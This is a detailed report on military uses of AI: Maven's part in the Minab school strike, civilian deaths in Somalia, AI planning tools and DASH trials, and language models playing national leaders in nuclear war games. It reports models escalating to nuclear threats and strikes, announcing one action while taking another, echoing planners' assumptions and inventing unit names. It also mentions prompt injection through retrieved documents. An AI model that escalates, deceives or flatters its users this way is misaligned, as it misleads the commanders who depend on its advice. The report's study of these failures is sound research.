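When staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, its entry still described it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing The New York Times. The site then became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

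Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which the department had cut heavily, reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

The officials said the order for an overwhelming first attack left too little time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in minutes, rather than the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts. But the school was a fixed building that had looked like a school for years, so the military could have checked it long before the order came. The military had satellite images that showed the change, and an analyst had noticed it, but no one corrected the entry.

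Sources disagree on the number of dead. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission also gives more than 150, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives more than 170. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan, citing the news agency Fars, gives 168, about 120 of them pupils. ARY News reports 168 students and 14 teachers, possibly because it mistook the total for the number of pupils.

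AI's role is the least certain part of the story. The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
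|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Missile fragments and accounts from US officials | Well established, though the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The target entry was years out of date | Satellite images and accounts from officials | Well supported |
| An analyst noted changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials | Plausible, but the note is not public |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials from the inquiry | Reported, without published records |
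| AI selected the school or raised its priority | None published | Unknown |
| Staff without AI would have caught the error | None published | Unknown |

People could have made the original mistake without AI by copying the same outdated entry onto a paper list. Maven may have made the mistake more dangerous by moving the entry through planning faster, or by giving staff the impression that a computer had already checked it. To find out, investigators would need Maven's logs, including records of which function recommended the site and what staff opened before they approved it.

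In September 2026 the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

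The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by mid-October 2026, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, which would not necessarily make it public.

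### Maven in Somalia and the Barisha strike

A single case cannot show whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm overall. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Its author, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers, from which the last row follows:

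| Airwars count | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

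The rise in the share of harmful strikes is weak evidence, because it is based on about nine strikes before Maven and just over 30 afterwards. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. In 2017 the Pentagon made drone strikes easier to order, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and required less certainty about civilian casualties, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). Shabibi acknowledges these changes and mentions the wider use of private contractors.

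Strikes seem to have become more frequent before Maven arrived. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, counts 19 strikes in 2016. If both counts use the same definition, most of the other 45 strikes in the "before" period took place in 2017, more than double the 2016 total. The looser rules are a better explanation for this first increase than Maven, which had not yet arrived.

It is also unclear how much US forces in Somalia used Maven at first. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that it was introduced at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, but analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first version. According to Manson's book, the earliest models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept doesn't apply these figures to Somalia.

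Even the number of civilian casualties is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two, a woman and a child in April 2018, from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

The Somalia figures show that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but not that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so outside researchers can't compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules.

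A 2019 strike in Syria shows how an AI detection can lead to civilian harm. That October, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat, who was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm. The attack killed his two friends. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

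Shabibi draws this account from Manson's book and Barakat's interviews with NPR. If the account is right, the software worked as designed and detected a real vehicle, but it could not determine whether the people inside were a threat. The detection alerted the commander to a vehicle he might otherwise never have known about, and he then had to decide during a raid whether farm workers were enemy fighters.

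### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters say AI protects civilians by making strikes more accurate. According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply contains no figures.

The best argument for this view is that people make terrible mistakes without AI. The crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification. In August 2021 the US misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare a whole target list with new images and lists of protected sites, which staff may not have time to do by hand.

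Palantir has built something like this since Minab. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, and has already caught some anomalies. This is the most concrete evidence for the supporters' case, but it comes from one unnamed person. A proper test would measure how many errors the function found, how many it missed and how many valid targets it wrongly flagged.

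A "precise" strike can mean that the missile hit the point it was aimed at, or that it was aimed at the right target. Better guidance improves only the missile's accuracy. In Minab, the missiles hit the building the planners had listed, but the list was wrong. Tests of image recognition offer little reassurance that AI would identify the right target, since Maven did worse than human analysts in the tests reported in 2024.

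Total civilian deaths can also rise even if each strike carries less risk to civilians. If AI reduced civilian deaths per strike by a third but allowed twice as many strikes, the total would rise by a third. Supporters and critics may therefore both be right if one side counts deaths per strike and the other counts total deaths.

The rules for approving strikes may matter more than the targeting software, because identifying a suspect more accurately doesn't protect the people near him. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 US and US-led air operations in those countries between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. Strikes at night or in the early morning caused especially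 heavy losses. A former Pentagon official explained that a suspect is more likely to be at home at those hours, but his family is too.

In early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for US strikes in Iraq. Local reports said the strikes killed up to three civilians. The US military confirmed one civilian death in July 2025, well over a year after the strikes, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is still not known whether Maven flagged the target of the strike that killed him, or whether the officer who approved the strike looked at anything besides Maven's output.

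## Drafting military plans

Besides choosing and checking targets, a headquarters' staff has to plan the wider operation, deciding which forces do what, where and when.

### From mission to orders

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a force of a few thousand soldiers, to seize a bridge before an enemy column reaches it. The brigade's staff starts with mission analysis, in which officers read the order, list its tasks, deadlines and limits, and work out what the enemy might do.

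The staff then develops several courses of action, such as flying troops to the far bank or driving up the main road. Staff officers play each one out against the enemy's likely response and compare the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes orders for the units below. US Army doctrine requires every course of action to be feasible, complete, suited to the mission, acceptable in its risks and clearly different from the others. A headquarters is also supposed to use no more than a third of the available time, leaving the rest for the units below to prepare.

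Language models help most at the beginning and end of this process. The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used them during a 2026 exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, according to an article by three of its staff officers for West Point's Modern War Institute. Software pulled tasks and deadlines out of the division's order and drafted parts of the mission analysis. Officers then worked out the course of action themselves at a map. The lead planner explained the result aloud for 20 minutes while a program transcribed him, and half an hour later an AI tool had produced a first draft of the brigade's order from the transcript. Another officer had AI write awkward questions about the plan, such as what happens to the artillery support if the main attack breaks through 30 minutes early.

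According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, kept AI out of developing courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students at the Marine Corps staff college also used a language model mostly for mission analysis. They used it more readily outside their own speciality. One artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when playing a logistics planner. This makes sense, since he had less to learn from it about artillery, but it means that people rely on the model most where they are least able to spot a wrong answer.

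### Three designs for a planning tool

A general chatbot answers from patterns it learned in training and whatever the user pastes in. It can turn rough notes into a well-formatted order, but it may guess at numbers. In May 2025, the US Army War College tested Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that when users asked for movement times, Donovan guessed them instead of calculating them. Newer models are stronger, but a year later the staff at Fort Polk still found travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes.

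A second design, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a set of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question. A planner can then check the answer against the passages. Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent facts, but the search may miss an annex or return an old version of an order. A document may also contain hidden instructions for the model (prompt injection).

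In the most elaborate design, one program writes options and a separate simulator or optimiser tests them. A simulator can move helicopters along a route minute by minute and subtract the fuel they burn, so it catches arithmetic errors that a chatbot would miss. But it tests only what its designers built into it, so a simulator that doesn't model weather will pass a plan that would fail in fog.

The Army is also trying to give planning software better information about terrain. Its experimental tool COA-GPT, which soldiers tried at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, lets planners sketch on a shared map instead of describing everything in words. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) promises plans in seconds rather than hours or days but includes no test results.

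### GenAI.mil and Thunderforge

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Google's retrieval system checked answers against stored Google search results, and some service members worried that those results would bring in bad data, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of*. In June 2026 the Department of War moved its policy-search tool, GAMECHANGER, to the platform. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

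By then 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*. Staff use the platform mainly for routine personnel, logistics and contracting documents, although the Pentagon also offers ChatGPT for unclassified planning papers. The platform accepts sensitive but not classified information, which rules out most war plans.

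Users can build AI agents on GenAI.mil without writing code. They made more than 103,000 in under five weeks, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026). These agents ran about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent, so many probably saw little use after their creators tried them. Another official said that agents had relieved short-staffed offices during the Iran war. He cited a team that used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress and called the report its best in five years (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

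Thunderforge is closer to actual war planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a contract to build a prototype of it. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the system combines Scale AI's agents with Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a platform from the weapons company Anduril. The US military headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first, to develop campaigns and divide resources across a whole region.

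Thunderforge uses the generate-and-test design. Its agents simulate scenarios and refine the proposed courses of action, according to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific headquarters planned to use it in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise. These announcements describe what the system is meant to do but include no measure of how good its plans are.

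### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of experiments in which software developers build planning tools and military crews try them in simulated battles. Six companies and one Air Force team took part in each of the second and third rounds in 2025.

In DASH 2, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Developers watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools to help them. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account, describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude said some of the software's options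 would not have worked. He said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

DASH 3 involved longer sequences of actions. For example, a plan for a bomber might also need tanker aircraft, reconnaissance and a way to suppress air defences. The figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Experiment | Machine | People | Share judged workable |
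|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, Claude's account | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Not all of the machine's; no percentage given |
| DASH 2, official account | Under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options | No time given | "On par"; one tool reached 70% |
| DASH 3, official account | Under one minute | About 19 minutes | 97% for the best machine tools, 48% for people |

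The last row compares the best machine results with typical human ones. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. Henley's article leaves out the other tools' scores, the number of plans and who judged them. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers had to announce effects such as airfield closures themselves. A tool could therefore score well in DASH 3 without being good at accounting for weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2.

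These results are consistent with Bell's experience at Fort Polk. The DASH developers built tools for a narrow problem, with known aircraft, weapons and targets. A brigade defending countryside has to judge hills, roads and an enemy's intentions, which are much harder to put into a program.

In a follow-on experiment in May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, one to recommend actions against a target, one to choose the means, and one to add supporting forces. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in that time, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission dominance*. That is one user's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when its project director spoke to DefenseScoop. As in Maven, linking the tools lets an early error carry through to later stages.

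British and Canadian operators used the tools in DASH 3, but it was a US programme. China's procurement requests for decision-support systems suggest that its army also wants planning aids.

### How errors show in a draft

Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination, because they produce likely wording that can include names that aren't real. At Fort Polk, AI tools gave units the wrong designations and made up names for control measures, the lines and points on a map that keep units from colliding or firing on each other. The invented names sounded right but didn't exist in the division's order. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to search for every name in the original order. The brigade's section chiefs found errors by checking the output, but nobody can say how many they missed.

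Models also tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support their own views. If a planner asks for the best way to use a road that he assumes is open, the draft may present the open road as a fact. He can spot this problem by looking for assumptions of his that the draft states as findings without new evidence. To test for it, he can start a new conversation and ask why the road might be closed.

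A model may also fail to point out what its users have overlooked. In a War College exercise in July 2025, students wrote policies in response to a Chinese cyberattack and never mentioned Taiwan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that Donovan didn't mention it either, although its first recommendation was far more aggressive than the students' final policy. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models are by design unable to spot this kind of omission. One classroom exercise can't establish that, and Donovan might well have raised Taiwan if asked directly for missing regional issues. The exercise does show that a staff shouldn't assume a plan is complete because a model hasn't pointed out any gaps.

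Several options can share one error. In DASH 2, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so one fault caused at least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations. In a written plan, the sign of a shared error is that every option relies on the same road, airfield or travel time. Staff can list each option's assumptions side by side and check which options would still work if one assumption were false.

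Models may also overlook limits on fuel, ammunition, time or weather. In another War College game, Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored the available resources. The players noticed half an hour later, yet one still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay", a clear case of automation bias. A draft may have missed such limits if it names forces without quantities, or gives a travel time without a distance and speed.

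### A helicopter plan that runs out of fuel

For the bridge mission, suppose a chatbot suggests flying troops to the far bank by helicopter. According to the draft, the landing zone is 200 kilometres away and "well within range", and the helicopters will return to base without refuelling. They fly at 240 kilometres an hour and carry fuel for 150 minutes, but the crews must keep 30 minutes in reserve, so they can plan to use 120 minutes. These figures are illustrative.

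The chatbot used the straight-line distance. An officer who traces the route on a map finds that it has to bend around an enemy air-defence battery, which makes it 260 kilometres. She also checks the forecast, which predicts a headwind of 40 kilometres an hour on the way out and the same wind behind the helicopters on the way back:

| | Chatbot's draft | Actual route | Actual route with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
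| Flight out | 50 minutes | 65 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Unloading with engines running | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Flight back | 50 minutes | 65 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Total | 110 minutes | 140 minutes | 144 minutes |
| Compared with the 120-minute limit | 10 minutes to spare | 20 minutes over | 24 minutes over |

The helicopters would land with six minutes of fuel left, so any delay at the bridge could make them run out on the way home. The wind increases the fuel needed for the round trip because the helicopters spend longer flying against it than with it.

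If the chatbot had also offered a night landing and a landing on the near bank, both using the same base and 200-kilometre figure, all three options could fail together. The officer could add a refuelling stop, but the plan would then need fuel trucks, soldiers to guard them and more time. She would have to check whether the troops could still reach the bridge before the enemy.

Her check takes a few minutes with a map and a calculator, and a program could do it faster. The check works because she gets the distance from the map rather than asking the chatbot whether its plan is feasible.

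### Does checking use up the time saved?

By Claude's figures, the DASH 2 software wrote each option about 400 times faster than people did, not counting the time needed to check it. If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, checking takes 20 minutes for the software's ten options and six minutes for the staff's three. Including the writing, the commander would get ten options in about 20 minutes with the software, or three in about 22 minutes without it. A staff that asked the software for only three options would finish in just over six minutes.

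Producing more options makes the problem worse. Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At two minutes each, checking those 300 would take ten hours. In practice, another program would have to discard most of them, and its errors would affect which options the commander saw.

Gains are more convincing where AI replaces typing and sorting. In a trial at the US Army's staff college, 14 students spent about five hours on a mission analysis, while two students with AI agents spent two hours, including an hour setting up the agents. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) rates the AI version as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on graphics. The AI version lacked risk assessments because of gaps in the agents' instructions. Equivalence is also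 an odd measure of quality, since it treats the human version as the standard even where the AI version was better.

At Fort Polk the brigade wrote three full orders in about 23 hours each. Bell says its battalions had their defences ready 72 hours early and used the time to rehearse and add obstacles. This is the best evidence that faster drafting can improve a plan, but it comes from the brigade itself, and no similar brigade did the same exercise without AI.

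The exercise also gave the brigade working internet connections, which an enemy would try to cut. The three staff officers recommend that units rehearse planning without their AI tools, because a staff that forgets how to write an order by hand could lose far more time than the software saved.

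## Simulating crises and wars

Armed forces cannot calculate what an enemy will do, so they study the question with war games, in which players make decisions for opposing sides and a referee or a computer works out the results. AI can write the scenario, play the enemy or summarise the game afterwards. Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in nuclear crises, and the results made headlines.

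### Training, exploring and testing a plan

A training game succeeds if its players make better decisions afterwards, even if its scenario could never happen. The evidence of success is how they perform in later exercises, not whether they won the game. Officers can play against an AI opponent at any hour and as often as they like, but those who learn to exploit patterns in its play may only have become better at beating that program.

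An exploratory game is used to study an unfamiliar problem, such as a crisis over Taiwan. It can show that something might happen, but not how likely it is. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that when a game is played only once or twice, how and why the players reached their decisions matters as well as what they decided. One game can still have a large influence. Proud Prophet, a US game played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

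Testing a plan requires the most evidence, because the staff has to try it against several enemy responses and compare it with other plans. But US regional commands run at best one game per plan, as Appleget, Kline and Burks describe. That game sets the commander's favourite course of action against the enemy's most likely one, so nobody learns what happens if the enemy does something else. A weak opposing player also leaves the plan untested against other enemy responses. The officer who brought war games to the US Naval War College in the 1880s wanted "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", according to CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*.

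Running a plan thousands of times on a computer doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the enemy. Suppose a program runs the bridge mission 1,000 times against an enemy who always advances along the main road, and the brigade wins 900 times. The staff reports a 90 percent chance of success, with a statistical margin of about two points. If the real enemy has a 30 percent chance of crossing at a ford instead, and the brigade then wins only 20 percent of the time, its true chance of success is 69 percent. Another 10,000 runs would narrow the margin but wouldn't reveal the ford. Trusting the 90 percent figure also gives the staff less reason to send a drone to look at the river.

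### War games that armed forces run with AI

The US Air Force first used WarMatrix, its AI war-gaming system, in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that more than 150 people took part and that the game had six moves, each covering 24 hours of the simulated war. The Air Force said in late 2025 that it wanted simulations to run 10,000 times faster than real time, which would let it simulate a 30-day campaign in just over four minutes.

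*Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) reports that WarMatrix also records key decisions and the evidence behind them. This record may matter more than speed, since a reviewer can use it to find the assumption that produced a surprising result. Both articles rely on an Air Force release, and neither mentions a language model.

Marines and other service members are due to play against an AI-controlled enemy in a US military tournament called Mindgame, in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, according to Harper (2026), *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*. The players also get a language-model tool for reviewing their games. It could give a losing player a convincing but invented reason for the defeat, so instructors should check its explanations against the log of moves.

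Interest in AI war games is spreading through military education. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)*, from the newsletter Wargaming Weekly (2026), lists the US Naval War College's first conference on AI in war games and the use of AI in games that evaluate officers. A flawed simulation in such an evaluation could affect an officer's career.

Panda and Reddie think language models are best used to support wargames with human players. A model can draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, suggest enemy responses and sort hundreds of pages of notes. People can check all of this work before relying on it. They are much more sceptical about replacing the players, because a game between language models produces data about the models and little evidence of how people behave in a crisis.

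### How a language model plays a president

To make a language model play a leader, researchers write a program that describes the situation in text, prompts the model for a decision and works out the consequences. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study that pits two invented nuclear powers against each other, shows how many choices go into such a program.

Each model first receives a role. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and its president is cautious but worried about looking weak. State Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable leader who takes risks. A scenario then sets the stakes. In one of the seven scenarios, allies will desert a leader who backs down.

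Each turn has three steps. The model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public statement of intent and a private action, which may differ. Both sides act at the same time. The program shows each model what its opponent announced and did over the last five turns, and keeps serious deceptions in this record for longer.

The model picks its action from 30 descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. It doesn't see the numbers that rank them. Once a side takes nuclear action, there is a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program replaces its choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. Only that side learns that the more extreme action was an accident.

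Finally, the program keeps score by giving territory to the side that escalates further, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that leads by five points wins outright. A threat to destroy cities counts no more than a milder nuclear threat until one side has used a nuclear weapon. The program doesn't show the models this formula, but it shows them the changes in territory, so they can learn that restraint loses territory.

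### What the experiments found

In the first widely discussed experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. All five are now long out of date.

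*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which most of this research does not do. Both played the same two-move game, without nuclear options, about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On others the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. For example, a model's aggressiveness could change if it was asked for a team's decisions without first writing out the team's discussion. The models also failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences.

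Payne used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were the players, and each model played six games against each other model and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. By Payne's count, 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller weapons, and 76 percent reached threats of all-out nuclear attack.

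| Model | Games in which it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | Games won against other models, no deadline | Games won against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. It reached the nuclear-strike level in one game in six without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that its training had taught it restraint, which it abandoned when it faced certain defeat. However, the games with deadlines also had their own scenarios, including one in which the other side was about to launch a nuclear attack, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

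Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and the accident rule forced GPT-5.2 into it in the other two. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

The 95 percent figure may overstate actual nuclear use because it includes every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and two of the higher actions are threats. Payne's paper mentions three cases of such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, though a strike may have followed later in those games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, whereas Payne's paper reports nuclear signalling in all of them.

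### Do language models escalate?

Payne's scoring rewards escalation, so it is unsurprising that the models escalated and refused to make concessions. Some scenarios add more pressure, such as the one about an imminent attack, which states that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". But the rules can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because GPT-5.2 held back under the same scoring in games without a deadline and lost every such game against other models. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

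In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result by letting the models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. Two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suspect that giving the models a set goal causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie point instead to the training text, since the classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve far more than ways to accept defeat. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. To find out whether the goal or the list of actions matters more, researchers would need to run four versions of one game, with and without a set goal and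 with and without a fixed list, many times each with the same models.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, is the largest recent test, and it uses short scenarios instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 questions. Each of eight models answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

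In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Much of the gap between Payne's 95 percent and this 2 percent arises because Payne's figure is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games of that length would include it. Reaching 95 percent would require a chance of about 9 percent per decision, so Payne's game still seems to have produced far more escalation.

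Small changes in a question can also change the models' answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when North Korea was making the decision, compared with 10 percent when the United States was. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since nuclear states differ in how readily they threaten to strike first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points but had no clear effect on most models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

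The models often changed their answers when only the order of the options changed. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer, whether alarming or reassuring, therefore shows little about a model.

These experiments also don't show that models are more warlike than people. Payne's games and the CSIS test had no human players. Payne compares the models' behavior with countries' record of not using nuclear weapons since 1945. But people in a war game don't face real deaths either, and League and Dawson note that games encourage players to act. People made the decisions in Proud Prophet, and it ended in nuclear war. A fairer test would give models and people the same game. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a suitable set of games,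 in which people with at least ten years of national-security experience handled a crisis between nuclear powers.

In other games between AI models, nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining, according to *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analyst's article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Every contest in Payne's tournament, by contrast, had a winner. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some models readily choose nuclear threats or strikes when a game gives them a goal, a deadline or a reward for doing so, not that language models escalate in general.

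### Why the results matter to a staff

Real military questions share many of these features. A commander gives the staff an objective and a deadline, and the staff may copy both into a prompt. If such wording pushes a model towards force, the model's restraint in a game without that wording offers little reassurance. Even a model with no authority over weapons could do harm by presenting a nuclear threat as one of three reasonable-looking options.

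It is unknown how much this would influence people. Officers might reject the option at once, or automation bias might lead a tired staff to treat it as normal. Jensen and colleagues tested models without the documents, instructions and tools that a military system would add, so their results can't be used to predict how a particular product will behave.

A staff can test its own system with little effort by asking the same question several times in new conversations. It can then remove the deadline, swap the countries' names and reverse the order of the options. If the recommendation changes for no military reason, the staff shouldn't rely on it. But consistent advice isn't necessarily safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the CSIS test and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

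### AI in nuclear warning and command

Nuclear warning systems monitor for signs of an attack, and command systems carry information to leaders and orders to the forces. Nuclear-armed states reveal very little about how much AI these systems contain, so public discussion is mostly about what AI could do in them.

The argument for using AI is that software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders longer to check the warning and calm the crisis (Chatham House, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025). The extra time helps only if leaders use it to check the warning.

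The argument against it is that warning systems can raise false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would almost certainly be much larger and did not treat the alert as real. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* notes that nobody can know whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion, since Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation.

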